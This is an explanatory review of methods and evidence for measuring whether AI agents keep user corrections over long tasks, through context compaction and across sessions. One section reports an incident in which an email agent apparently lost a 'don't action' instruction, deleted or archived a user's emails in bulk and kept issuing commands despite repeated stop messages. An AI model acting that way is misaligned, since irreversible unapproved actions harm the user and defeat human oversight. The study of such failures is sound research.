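# Measuring whether AI agents retain user corrections over long tasks and across sessions

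## What a retained correction is and how a test of it is built

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages, and using the results to choose the next step. Some runs last for hours. People correct agents along the way and expect the corrections to last. Someone who tells a coding agent not to change the configuration file, for example, does not want to repeat it the next morning. A correction is retained if, after a delay, it still changes what the agent does wherever it applies. Measuring retention takes care because an agent can fail at several points between receiving a correction and acting on it, and can also do the right thing for reasons unrelated to the correction.

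A language model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change when people use it, so a correction can influence later behaviour only as text. A model's context is the text it can see when it produces its next output, including the user's messages, its own earlier outputs and the files it has opened. The context window is the maximum length of that text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A session is one continuous conversation or run. The context is lost when the session ends, and the next session starts empty unless software has saved something. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) gives the example of a security analyst who has to tell an agent every day to check access policies before network settings.

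Two mechanisms, compaction and persistent memory, carry text past these limits. Compaction replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working when its window is nearly full. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models compacted conversations of about 100,000 tokens into summaries that averaged between roughly 350 and 860 tokens, depending on the model and the material. Persistent memory consists of notes, rules or records that are stored outside the context and that software supplies to later sessions. It may be a plain file of project rules or a database that a memory system fills automatically.

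### Corrections, facts, requests and standing instructions

A correction is a user's statement that something the agent did was wrong or unwanted, and it should change what the agent does from then on. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example paraphrased from a real user's exchanges with a coding agent: "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." Debug files are scratch scripts and logs that an agent writes while looking for a fault and that are not needed once the work is done.

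A fact about the user, such as "my team is in Lisbon", is information for the agent to remember. The complaint about debug files concerns how the agent works, so an agent that leaves the files there again next week has failed the user even if it can recite the complaint.

A one-off request, such as "refactor this file", ends with its task. Zhou and colleagues also treat "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" as one-off, whereas "in this project, do not add new dependencies" sets a rule for the whole project. A few words determine a correction's scope, meaning the tasks, projects or period it applies to.

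A standing instruction applies to future work, but the user gives it without the agent first making a mistake. Wang and colleagues study such instructions as "side constraints", which are requirements about how the agent should carry out a task that don't change the goal. A side constraint holds until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends.

A correction usually implies a standing instruction without stating it. In the debug-files message, the word "again" is almost the only sign that the user means more than today's files, and the message doesn't mention a project. Wang and colleagues have a model pick out lasting instructions by asking whether each one would still apply if the user asked an unrelated question several turns later. The debug-files instruction probably would if the new request produced debug files, and otherwise there would be nothing to apply it to. Wang and colleagues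 also tell the model to drop uncertain cases and one-off corrections, so a system that used their prompt might well discard the debug-files correction.

The difference between a correction and a standing instruction matters when interpreting the evidence, because many experiments use an instruction where a correction would be closer to the question. An experimenter can insert an instruction anywhere in a conversation without waiting for the agent to make a mistake. But an instruction like "for the rest of this session, ask before deleting" states the rule outright, so the agent has much less to work out.

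### Where a correction gets lost

Six steps separate the complaint about debug files from a clean workspace next week, and the agent or the software around it can lose the correction at any of them.

1. Noticing it. Corrections often come as asides. Vahdat and Vaezipoor give "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts" as one that looks like a casual remark. Their software searches for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", with a language model as a fallback. The debug-files message contains none of those three words.
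2. Judging it lasting. The agent may delete today's files and treat the matter as closed. It has then obeyed the second sentence and ignored "again".
3. Storing or summarising it. Within a session the correction has to come through compaction, and its presence in the summary afterwards is summary survival. Across sessions, software has to save it in a usable form. "The user likes a tidy workspace" would be a poor record, because it leaves out both the files and the moment to remove them.
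4. Supplying it later. Memory systems commonly choose records by their similarity to the current request, and "add a retry to the upload function" has nothing in common with a note about debug files. Vahdat and Vaezipoor ran into this with formatting rules: a rule about the USD symbol does not resemble a question about a particular company.
5. Applying it. The rule may be in the context while the agent leaves the files behind anyway. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for carrying out an intention at a later cue in the middle of other activity, and Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, test agents for it over a simulated week. For the debug files the cue is the agent's own decision to stop, which is easy to run past.
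6. Applying it only within its scope. An agent that deletes a log the user asked for, or clears out scratch files in a project whose owner wants them, has carried the correction too far.

Recall means that the correction is still available to the agent, in its context, a summary or a memory record, or that the agent can state it when asked. Compliance means that the agent's action, reply or finished work satisfies the correction. In an example of recall without compliance from *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026), an assistant has a user's peanut allergy in memory but recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

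Researchers divide the sequence differently. Vahdat and Vaezipoor name four layers, which are capture, store, retrieve and inject. *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for the memory of conversational assistants, sorts failures into write, read and utilisation. Its "write" category covers the first three steps of the sequence, which suits the personal details it tests. For corrections, that category would not distinguish an agent that never noticed the complaint from one that decided it applied only to that day.

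### The four parts of a test

A test of retention needs a correction, a delay, a probe and a way of scoring.

The correction can be a fixed sentence. Wang and colleagues wrote fifteen constraints by hand and added them to chosen user turns in prepared conversations, so that every system received the same words in the same place. Zhou and colleagues instead used a simulated user, a language model that reacts to what the agent has just done. This is closer to real use because the complaint fits an actual error, but two agents in the same experiment may receive different corrections, and a careful agent may receive fewer.

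The delay between a correction and its test is filled with other work. Elapsed time matters little, because a model's context does not fade with time. The result depends more on how much unrelated text has accumulated, whether the context has been compacted, and whether the session has ended. Each of these tests a different step of retention, so "the agent kept the correction for two hours" means little without a description of what happened in those two hours.

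The delayed probe is a later situation, separated from the correction by other work, in which the corrected behaviour could occur again and nothing reminds the agent of the correction. If the next task is to explain a function, the agent creates no debug files and passes whether or not it retained the correction. If the task ends with "and tidy up after yourself", the experimenter has restated the correction. Vahdat and Vaezipoor correct the agent on work about one company and probe it with work about another, so it cannot pass by copying the corrected output. The form of the probe also matters, because a multiple-choice question, unlike an ordinary task, shows the model the compliant behaviour as one of the options.

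A rule about debug files is easy to score, because a script can list what is left in the workspace. A rule such as "explain the important tradeoffs" needs a person or a judge model, which is a language model that decides whether an output satisfies a rule. Vahdat and Vaezipoor combine automatic checks with a judge model that grades each output against a short list of criteria. A failed automatic check sets the grade to zero regardless of the judge's decision. The test designer also has to decide how to score probes on which the rule never came into play. Counting them as passes raises the score of every agent, including one that has forgotten everything.

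### Baseline and ceiling

Testing whether a correction had any effect requires two comparison conditions. The baseline is the agent's compliance on the same probes when the user never gave the correction. The ceiling is its compliance when the experimenter places the correction in front of it just before the probe. Without these conditions, nobody can tell whether the correction affected an agent that leaves a clean workspace on 60% of the probes. The agent might clean up that often without the correction, or 60% might be the best it manages with the instruction directly in front of it.

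Baseline scores vary widely. On the two-option questions of Wang and colleagues, a model that had never received the constraint still chose the compliant answer 46% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. In the benchmark of Vahdat and Vaezipoor, an agent with no memory scored 0% in two of the nine categories but 50% in the category on scope, so a memory system that scored 50% on scope would have shown no improvement. The agent without memory probably scored 50% because the correct behavior in some of those scenarios is to leave a rule unused, and an agent without rules cannot misapply one.

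For each judgement, Feng and colleagues have a judge model compare an assistant's reply with memory to the same model's reply without it. The reply with memory passes only if it takes better account of the user's preference. A system therefore gets little credit for what the model would have done anyway, but the method gives no separate figure for that default behaviour.

The ceiling condition tests only whether the agent applies a correction, skipping every step from noticing it to supplying it. If an agent with the debug-files rule in the latest message it received still leaves files behind on one probe in ten, the cause may be poor instruction-following, a vague rule or a scoring mistake, but not forgetting.

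### The normalised score

With the three rates in hand, a single figure can place the observed result between the other two:

normalised score = (observed − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Wang and colleagues publish a score of this form as "effective retention", and Cheng and colleagues use the same arithmetic for their memory score, with random answering as the lower end. Random answering is a weaker comparison than a true baseline when the model has default behaviors, because an agent that tidies up by default will beat chance even with an empty memory.

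In an invented example for the debug files, the baseline is 30%, the ceiling is 90% and the observed rate is 60%. The score is (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 0.5, so half of the improvement that the correction could have produced remained after the delay. One reading is that the correction works at full strength on a share *r* of the probes and has no effect on the rest. The observed rate is then *r* × ceiling + (1 − *r*) × baseline, and solving for *r* gives the formula for the score. But the score could also be 0.5 if the correction had a weakened effect on every probe, so the score alone does not show which of the two happened.

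It can also mislead outright. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Baseline | Observed | Ceiling | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debug files, as above | 30% | 60% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Ceiling close to baseline | 85% | 88% | 90% | 0.6 |
| Low ceiling | 10% | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Observed below baseline | 30% | 24% | 90% | −0.1 |

When the ceiling and baseline are close, the division magnifies noise. With 100 probes, a measured rate of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which becomes 0.08 on the score in the first row. In the second row, the standard error is only about 3 points but becomes 0.65 on the score, not counting error in the baseline and ceiling. If the baseline and ceiling are equal, as they are for an agent that always cleans up without being corrected, the score is undefined.

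In the third row, an agent that leaves debug files behind four times out of five gets a perfect score because its compliance didn't drop during the delay. The user is still annoyed, so the raw rates should appear next to the score wherever it is reported.

Negative scores can reflect a real effect. *Governance Decay (2026)*, a study of safety rules under compaction, found that compacting a rule away can be worse than never stating it. It attributes this to the summary, which drops the rule but keeps the pending task and presents it as normal business. Scores can also be slightly above 1 because the ceiling is itself a measurement. Wang and colleagues report one case with 96.3% observed against a ceiling of 96.0%.

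Wang and colleagues could not compute the score for constraints that came from real GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests on a code-hosting site), because the agent had worked with the constraint in view from the start and no version of the history without it existed. Any record of real work has the same problem. *PRECEPT (2026)*, which examines whether coding agents reintroduce security flaws they have already fixed, instead subtracts how often the flaw appears after an earlier fix from how often it appears without one. A difference stays stable when the gap is small, but it does not show how much improvement was possible.

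### The kinds of study

Researchers have studied retained corrections in several ways. Some read records of real working sessions, as *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly (2026)* does for coding sessions that went through compaction. Delayed-probe studies use one long conversation and vary what comes between the instruction and the probe. Compaction tests examine the summary, the agent's behaviour before and after compaction, or both. Frozen-memory tests let an agent collect corrections over a set of learning tasks, then lock its memory and give it new tasks with no further corrections. Memory benchmarks score answers or finished tasks that depend on information from earlier in a conversation or from earlier sessions. Paired tests ask the agent to state a preference and separately check whether it acts on that preference. Recurrence tests have an agent fix an error, then look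 for the same error in its later work. Fidelity studies check whether simulated users complain at the same moments and about the same things as real users.

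## Records of real working sessions

Records of real use contain corrections that people gave in their own words, at moments they chose, because an agent had annoyed them. Most come from programming, where software can save the whole exchange between a developer and a coding agent. They show what users object to and sometimes what happened after they objected. None includes the baseline or the ceiling needed to calculate a retention score.

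### How often users push back

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of the same name, collected from public code repositories (shared project folders) on GitHub. The sessions come from developers who installed Entire.io, a tool that records their sessions with coding agents and links each one to the code they then commit (save to the project's history). In September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and more than 700 repositories, with over 229,000 user messages and 2 million agent actions.

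The researchers had a language model sort user messages into ordinary requests and three kinds of pushback: corrections ("you changed the wrong file"), rejections ("undo that") and failure reports ("this still doesn't work"). They counted interruptions separately. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In those sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted in another 4.5%, so about half of the turns contained some sign that the agent had not done what the user wanted.

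Far fewer than half of the sessions will have contained a correction that ought to last. The "correction" label also covers users who change their minds ("actually, let's do X instead") when the agent has done nothing wrong. Users who report a failure, as in "same error, try again", are asking for another attempt at the current bug, not setting a rule for later work. The total also depends on the mix of projects, because pushback reached 74% among messages about a program's visual interface.

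The labels are also rough. To label one message, the model has to read the whole session up to that point, which takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. On 100 messages that people had labelled, it correctly distinguished pushback from ordinary requests 79% of the time and chose the right one of the four labels 67% of the time. Two people independently labelling 90 messages agreed 94% of the time on the first task and 89% on the second.

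Some of the "user" messages may not come from users. *RealSWE* (2026), which evaluates coding agents on realistic requests, draws on the opening messages in an earlier SWE-chat snapshot of 5,851 sessions. In the filtered set reviewed for that paper, more than half of the messages recorded as the user's were text produced by an agent or wrapping added by a tool. Baumann and colleagues remove data that looks bot-generated, but it isn't clear that this catches agent or tool text inside an otherwise human session.

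SWE-chat could in principle show whether corrections last across sessions, because 78% of its users contributed more than one. However, its published labels describe each message in the context of its own session and do not link complaints across sessions. Corrections also fail within single sessions, but not always because the agent forgot them. In one session with a success score of 10 out of 100, the agent kept changing the wrong animation parameter although the user corrected it more than once. It was acting on an unchecked assumption about the code and would probably have made the same mistake with the correction directly in view.

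### What summaries dropped in 44 sessions

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* includes an audit of 44 SWE-chat sessions that ran long enough to go through compaction. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 the conversation up to a compaction and asked it to list the constraints the user had imposed. A constraint counted only if the user had stated it outright, later behaviour could follow or violate it, and it still applied at the time of compaction. The model had to quote the user's words for each one. This produced 269 constraints.

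Sonnet 5 then judged whether an agent working from the next summary alone would still know about each constraint. It saw the constraints and the summary, but not the conversation. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints. The 19% they dropped includes three that the summary contradicted.

In a separate step, a judge model sorted the constraints into seven categories, which the researchers had drawn up after reading a sample.

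| Category | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Feature requirement | Something to build, or how it should behave |
| Technical parameter | An exact value, such as a port number, a file path or a function name |
| Process instruction | How the agent should go about its work, such as pausing for review between phases |
| Scope exclusion | What the agent may not change or do, such as "don't touch X" |
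| Named source or tool | A particular program, document or library that the agent must use |
| Structural convention | A rule of format or order, such as keeping one section last |
| Soft preference | Tone, depth or style of communication |

The summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which made up 35.7% of the constraints. They dropped process instructions and scope exclusions about six times as often, at 35.9% and 36.8%. The complaint about debug files would most likely count as a process instruction. Corrections to how an agent works, rather than to what it produces, therefore seem to be among the constraints that summaries lose most easily.

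The researchers think the summarising model keeps what the agent needs to continue the task, and the agent can continue without knowing that it should have asked first. A requested feature also leaves traces in the code, where the agent can find it again, while an instruction like "pause for review" may exist only in the conversation. This explanation is plausible, but the audit doesn't test it.

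The direction of the sixfold difference is fairly certain, but its size is not, because it rests on few cases. The percentages correspond to 6 dropped feature requirements out of 96 and 14 dropped process instructions out of 39. A rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 2.4 to 14, and it treats the constraints as independent, although each session supplied about six of them on average.

The audit also depends on judge models at every stage. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, repeated the judgements, the overall loss was 24.5%. The two judges agreed on 88.8% of the constraints, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (a measure of agreement that allows for chance, on which 1 is perfect). Most of their disagreements were over constraints that Sonnet 5 marked as preserved and GPT-5.6 Sol marked as lost. Feature requirements again had the lowest loss. But both judges used the list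 that Sonnet 5 had extracted, so neither could assess a constraint missing from it. The researchers call the list human-validated but report no figures for agreement between people and the judges on these sessions.

The 81% is not the share of corrections that survive, because the list mixes requirements that users set at the start with those they added after a mistake. The list also leaves out inferred preferences and requests that the agent had already carried out, so "Clean them before stopping" could easily have been excluded. The judge looked only at the next summary, but in the same study's controlled runs on a benchmark called ProgramBench, rules kept disappearing as compactions accumulated.

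The researchers also checked whether the agents violated constraints that became relevant again after the compaction. The agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%), a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.28). The two groups also differ in makeup, since feature requirements account for 45 of the preserved constraints and none of the dropped ones. Among process instructions alone, agents violated 4 of 7 that the summary had dropped and 3 of 19 that it had kept. This is consistent with the loss making violations more likely, but seven cases are weak evidence. Scope exclusions show no similar pattern, with no violations in 6 dropped cases and one in 19 preserved cases.

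Even a clear difference would have needed careful interpretation, because a constraint missing from the summary may come back if the user repeats it or if a project rules file also contains it.

### One user's corrections over two months

Zhou and colleagues started from conflicts between user and agent, whereas the audit starts from what users asked for. They took 32 transcripts, each about a million tokens long, from roughly two months of one person's daily work with coding agents. After removing project names, file paths and other identifying details, they extracted 142 cases in which they could pair a correction by the user with agent behaviour that violated it.

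These cases are more relevant to whether agents retain corrections than any of the SWE-chat figures, because each contains a real correction and the behaviour it addressed. But the definition doesn't specify whether the violating behaviour came before or after the correction. A case shows that the agent failed to retain the correction only if the behaviour came afterwards, since otherwise it may just be the mistake that prompted the correction.

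Indirect evidence suggests that many of the complaints were repeats. Zhou and colleagues set aside 19 cases for a diagnostic test that compares ways of giving an agent such preferences. The other 123 came down to 29 distinct rules, so the user raised the same matter about four times on average over two months. This fits the word "again" in the debug-files message. The researchers don't say how many repeats came within one session, after a compaction or in a new session, and each would point to a different failure.

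The 142 cases also do not give a failure rate, because nobody counted the occasions on which the agents respected an earlier correction. The agents could have ignored most of what they were told or slipped only occasionally over some 32 million tokens. Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose a single user to keep differences between people out of their diagnostic, and they say it is not meant to estimate how agents perform for users in general.

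### An inbox cleared without approval

A widely discussed report from early 2026 describes an agent that apparently lost an instruction in the middle of a job. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent she ran on a Mac mini. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began removing emails in bulk.

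Simon Willison describes her screenshots as showing that she told the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 in the evening while it kept issuing commands. She ran to the computer and killed the processes. The agent later wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only an attempt to delete them.

Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". She is the best-placed witness, and her explanation fits what the audit found about instructions of this kind, but it is still an inference. No account of the incident reproduces the summary, so readers cannot check whether it included the instruction. Yue had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files beforehand. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director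 handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as wondering whether she had missed one: "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

The agent's reply afterwards is weak evidence of whether the rule survived compaction. When Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This seems to contradict her account, since it suggests that the agent recalled the rule but didn't follow it. But her question had just restated the rule, so the agent could say it remembered whether or not the rule had survived.

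The commands to stop were corrections in the full sense, and the agent did not follow them even though only minutes had passed. It is unknown whether the agent received them while it was busy. If it didn't, the failure lay in how the software delivers messages during a run. Finding out what compaction contributed would require repeating the job under controlled conditions, and researchers have run an inbox experiment of this kind.

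### Why records do not yield a rate

A retention rate is the number of times the agent followed a correction after a delay, divided by the number of times the correction applied. Neither number is easy to find in a log, because complaints stand out most, and a complaint appears only when the agent erred and the user both noticed and reported the error.

If a user complains about debug files on Monday and doesn't mention them again that week, the agent may have cleaned up every time. It may instead have had no reason to create such files, just as half of the dropped constraints in the 44-session audit never became relevant again. Or it may have left files that the user overlooked or deleted without comment.

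Users often make such repairs silently. In SWE-chat, only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into commits, and the largest share of the lost code was code that users chose to leave out. A user who has given up correcting an agent looks the same in the log as one who is satisfied with it. Baumann and colleagues found that the rate of pushback stayed roughly level from January to September 2026, but for the same reason this is weak evidence about whether agents retain corrections. The rate could have stayed level because agents retained nothing, or because they retained a lot while their users moved on to harder requests.

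Without a matched control, a correction can also appear to work when it has no effect. Corrections follow bad outputs, so the next output will tend to be better anyway. If an agent leaves debug files behind on a random half of its tasks, it will leave a clean workspace on half of the tasks that come right after a complaint. Anyone who compared the task before each complaint with the task after it would see compliance rise from 0% to 50% and might credit the correction with the whole increase. Users who never complained are not a suitable control group, because their agents may have made fewer mistakes.

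The developers in these records are also self-selected. SWE-chat covers early adopters of one tool who work in public, and about 16% of its sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the tool. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses a larger collection of 20,574 sessions, but 5,785 come from SWE-chat and the rest from chat histories that developers had left in public GitHub repositories. Neither collection includes private company code.

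Abandoned work is also missing. Entire.io's logs enter the dataset only with committed code, so the dataset excludes cases where a developer discards all of an agent's work because the agent keeps ignoring a correction. Baumann and colleagues calculate how much such gaps could affect their own measure, a model's rating of each session's success from 0 to 100. The observed mean is 73.2, but it would be 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero.

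## Delayed probes within one long conversation

In logs of real work, researchers can tell that an agent has lost a correction only when the user complains again. In a delayed-probe test, the experimenter decides when the correction arrives and when it next applies, so the test records when the agent follows the correction as well as when it doesn't. A single-session test for the debug-files complaint would have four steps.

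1. Give the rule. The agent fixes a small bug and leaves scratch files behind, and the user tells it to clean them up before stopping.
2. Fill the gap. The user asks for work that produces no debug files, such as explaining a module or renaming a setting.
3. Invite the old behaviour. The user reports a fault that is hard to trace without scratch scripts and logs, and says nothing about tidying up.
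4. Score it. When the agent stops, a script lists the files it has left.

A depth sweep repeats the test many times with different amounts of filler to measure how compliance changes with delay. It also needs baseline runs in which the user never complains.

### Choices that change the result

The simplest unit of delay is the turn, meaning one user message and everything the agent does in response. A turn may add a few hundred words to the context in ordinary chat, but far more in agent work. The coding agents in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which studies users who keep changing their requests, could make 100 tool calls for each user message, mostly to search and read files. Ten turns of agent work can therefore be a much longer delay than ten turns of chat. Tokens measure the amount of text more directly and tool calls measure the amount of work, but neither measures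 how often the corrected behaviour could have come up between the correction and the probe.

Moving the probe later makes the correction older and the conversation longer. To separate these effects, an experimenter can hold the length fixed and move the correction. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places rules at different turns of a conversation and scores only the last reply, so it can compare old rules with recent ones on the same probe.

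The filler can be natural work or padding. Natural work is realistic, but it may happen to repeat or contradict the correction. Padding gives exact control over length, though a model may ignore meaningless text more easily than a real file listing. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark with conversations of 12 to 76 turns, fixes the answers and scoring criteria before adding unrelated topics, so the filler cannot alter what counts as correct.

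The filler also contains the agent's own replies. If the agent breaks a rule at turn 10, the mistake is still in the context at turn 16, where the model may copy it. Supplying a prepared history avoids this. Xu and colleagues had strong models write every earlier reply in advance, so all the models they tested continued from identical text. However, a model that would have broken the rule early then gets a cleaner history than it would have produced itself.

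A probe can be a task that arises in the work or a direct question. Asking "What did I tell you about debug files?" tests recall, but it also reminds the agent about debug files, so the next task can't show whether the agent would have cleaned up unprompted. Probes that arise in the work have a different weakness because some call for more output than others. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) lists answer length, input length and the number of instructions among the things that make models follow instructions less well. A sweep should therefore use probes that call for about the same amount of writing at every delay.

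Putting several probes in one run saves money because the agent does the filler work only once, but each probe can act as a reminder. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested explicit reminders by putting a four-phase plan for fixing bugs back into a coding agent's context every five steps. Compliance with the plan improved for one of the four models and stayed about the same for the others, and all four fixed more bugs. The models are older, such as GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3, and a repeated plan is a much stronger reminder than a task that happens to involve scratch files. Still, asking about the rule every ten turns also reminds the agent of it. Using one probe per run avoids the problem, but testing six delays under two conditions, with 30 runs of each combination, then takes 360 runs per model.

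### Eight rules at six depths

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports sweeps of that size on 12 models from eight providers. The agent investigates why a web application lost contact with its cache, using tools that return prepared logs and files. At turn 2 the user tells it to read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three rules require every reply to start with a status label, end with an audit marker and include the incident number. The other five forbid bullet points, Markdown headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

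From turn 6 onwards, the user sends the same message each turn, asking the agent to continue and say what to look at next. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, depending on the run, the user asks for a detailed written summary of the incident, which models often write with bullet points. A program checks the summary against all eight rules by matching text, so the result does not depend on a judge model.

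Gamage varied the tools in the context to separate the effect of depth from the effect of extra text. In the plain condition, the agent has three basic tools. A second condition adds descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. A padding condition replaces these with 20 descriptions of roughly similar length that are unrelated to cloud operations. The paper's total of 4,416 trials covers only the first two conditions. The padding condition adds 360 trials, on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

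Results are broken down by rule for four models. The table shows the percentage of summaries that obeyed the rule against bullet points, based on about 30 runs per figure.

| Model and condition | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 3, plain | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3, cloud tools | 50 | 53 | 37 | 43 | 33 | 20 |
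| Qwen 3.5 397B, plain | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B, cloud tools | 10 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Nemotron 120B, plain | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
| Nemotron 120B, cloud tools | 43 | 37 | 40 | 23 | 33 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B, plain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B, cloud tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 97 |

In the plain condition, compliance for Mistral Large 3 fell from 73% (22 of 30 runs) at turn 5 to 33% (10 of 30) at turn 16. Over the same turns, all its summaries included the incident number and the status label. Gamage reports that the required elements held at 100%, which is true of those two, but the closing marker dipped to 93%. The trials peaked at roughly 35,000 tokens, far too few to need compaction, so the rules were still in the context when the model broke them.

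Gemma 4 31B barely declined, with two violations in 185 runs with the cloud tools and none without them. This makes a scoring error an unlikely explanation for the other models' results and shows that a long conversation does not cause this decline in every model.

The contrast between requirements and prohibitions is much clearer in Mistral than in the other models. Qwen's summaries included the closing marker only 23% to 47% of the time in the plain condition. Nemotron left out all three required elements more often at turn 5 than at any later depth, and its compliance with the bullet-point rule dropped after turn 5 and then fluctuated.

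Gamage's explanation is that the rules get a smaller share of the model's attention as other text accumulates, and that prohibitions suffer most because the model has to suppress a habit in every reply. Another explanation is that the model may be imitating its own earlier replies. A reply that includes the incident number is an example for the next one, but a reply without bullet points is barely noticeable as an example of avoiding them, and a reply with bullet points is an example of breaking the rule. Gamage accepts that the design cannot separate these explanations. Testing with a prepared history in which every earlier reply obeyed the rules would help separate them.

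The evidence on extra text is mixed. With the cloud tools, Mistral's compliance was already down to 50% at turn 5, but from turn 10 onwards there was no consistent gap between the two conditions. Across the whole study, token count predicted failures, and turn number did not improve the prediction. However, chat systems usually place tool descriptions at the start of the context, so the added tokens may not fall between the rule and the probe, in which case they don't lengthen the delay. In the padding condition, the neutral descriptions reproduced 38% of the cloud tools' effect on Gemini and none of it on Llama, so the content of the extra text seems to matter as well as its length. Neither model is among the four in the table.

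For the other eight models, Gamage reports only the share of runs in which the model broke at least one rule. In the plain condition, this share rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 23% to 70% for Claude 3 Haiku. For GPT-4.1 it went up and down without a trend. GPT-4o mini broke a rule in every run at every depth, so this measure could not show its rule-following getting worse.

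Every condition includes the policy file, so the study has no baseline. Without the policy, summaries of this kind would probably contain bullet points nearly every time, which would put baseline compliance near 0%. With a baseline of 0% and the turn 5 score as the ceiling, Mistral's normalised score at turn 16 is 33 / 73, or about 0.45.

The 30 runs at each depth are also not fully independent. In the plain condition, they all use the same script, the same prepared tool results and a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. They therefore measure how often one particular conversation goes wrong, and a different conversation might go wrong at quite different turns.

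### The turn at which compliance crosses 50%

Gamage condenses each curve into the turn at which compliance with the bullet-point rule falls through 50%. Since the tests cover only six depths, the figure comes from drawing a straight line between two neighbouring ones:

crossing turn = *a* + (*C*a − 50) / (*C*a − *C*b) × (*b* − *a*)

Here *a* is the last tested turn with compliance above 50%, *b* is the next tested turn, and *C*a and *C*b are the two compliance rates in percent. Mistral complied in 16 of 30 runs (53.3%) at turn 10 and 11 of 30 (36.7%) at turn 13, so the crossing is at turn 10 + (3.3 / 16.7) × 3 = 10.6.

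That is less precise than it looks. With 30 runs, a measured 53% has a 95% interval from about 36% to 70%. Gamage's own interval for the crossing spans turn 5.0 to turn 16.7, more than half of the tested range.

The published crossing for Qwen, 7.1, also doesn't fit the paper's definition, which uses the runs with cloud tools. Qwen was at 10% from the start of those runs, so it had no crossing. The figure instead matches the plain condition, where interpolating between 60% at turn 5 and 36.7% at turn 10 gives 5 + (10 / 23.3) × 5 = 7.1. For Nemotron the paper gives "> 25", which suggests that compliance lasted beyond turn 25. In the runs with cloud tools, however, it was below 50% at every depth, and in the plain condition it fell below 50% by turn 10 and was back at 60% by turn 16. A single crossing point makes sense only for a curve that starts above 50% and keeps falling.

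Gamage recommends restating the rules before the crossing point and writes that this restores compliance, but none of the three conditions restates them.

These results are limited evidence about corrections. The agent received the rules in a policy file before it had done anything wrong, whereas after a real correction the context also holds the mistake, the complaint and usually a repaired version. This extra context might make the rule clearer, or it might give the agent one more example of the mistake to copy. The rules also concern arbitrary formatting, and Gamage says that nobody has tested whether more meaningful rules decay at the same rate. Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B all date from 2024, and other models in the study have newer successors.

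### Longer conversations

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) extended the delay to 50 turns and took its rules from real users. A language model extracted rules about style, format, wording and length, such as "Don't use any pronouns", from chats recorded in 2023. The researchers kept only rules that at least 70% of uninstructed replies broke, so baseline compliance was low. Simulated users then asked a series of everyday questions, and a judge model checked every reply against the rules in force.

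With a single rule stated at the start, average compliance across the 11 models dropped by 26% between the first turn and the fiftieth. The drop was 38% when three rules were stated together at the start and 63% when three rules were added one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% in the single-rule conversations. The experiment does not fully separate weaker compliance with a rule still in context from loss of the rule itself, because the software removed the oldest part of any conversation that outgrew a model's context window, starting with the opening turn.

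One version of the test, in which the user replaces the rule every five or ten turns, comes closer to a correction. Compliance returned to its first-turn level after each replacement, then often fell faster than it had after the first turn. This may be partly because the context by then held many replies written under earlier rules. If the same happens with corrections, a test that checks only the next reply or two would overestimate retention.

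In *ComplexIF*, by contrast, Xu and colleagues found no detectable effect of conversation length between four and ten turns across 14 models, and the models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. But with three rules in force, most models passed about a third as often as they did with one. Some of the large drop in *SEQUOR* as rules accumulate therefore probably comes from the difficulty of satisfying several at once, whatever their age.

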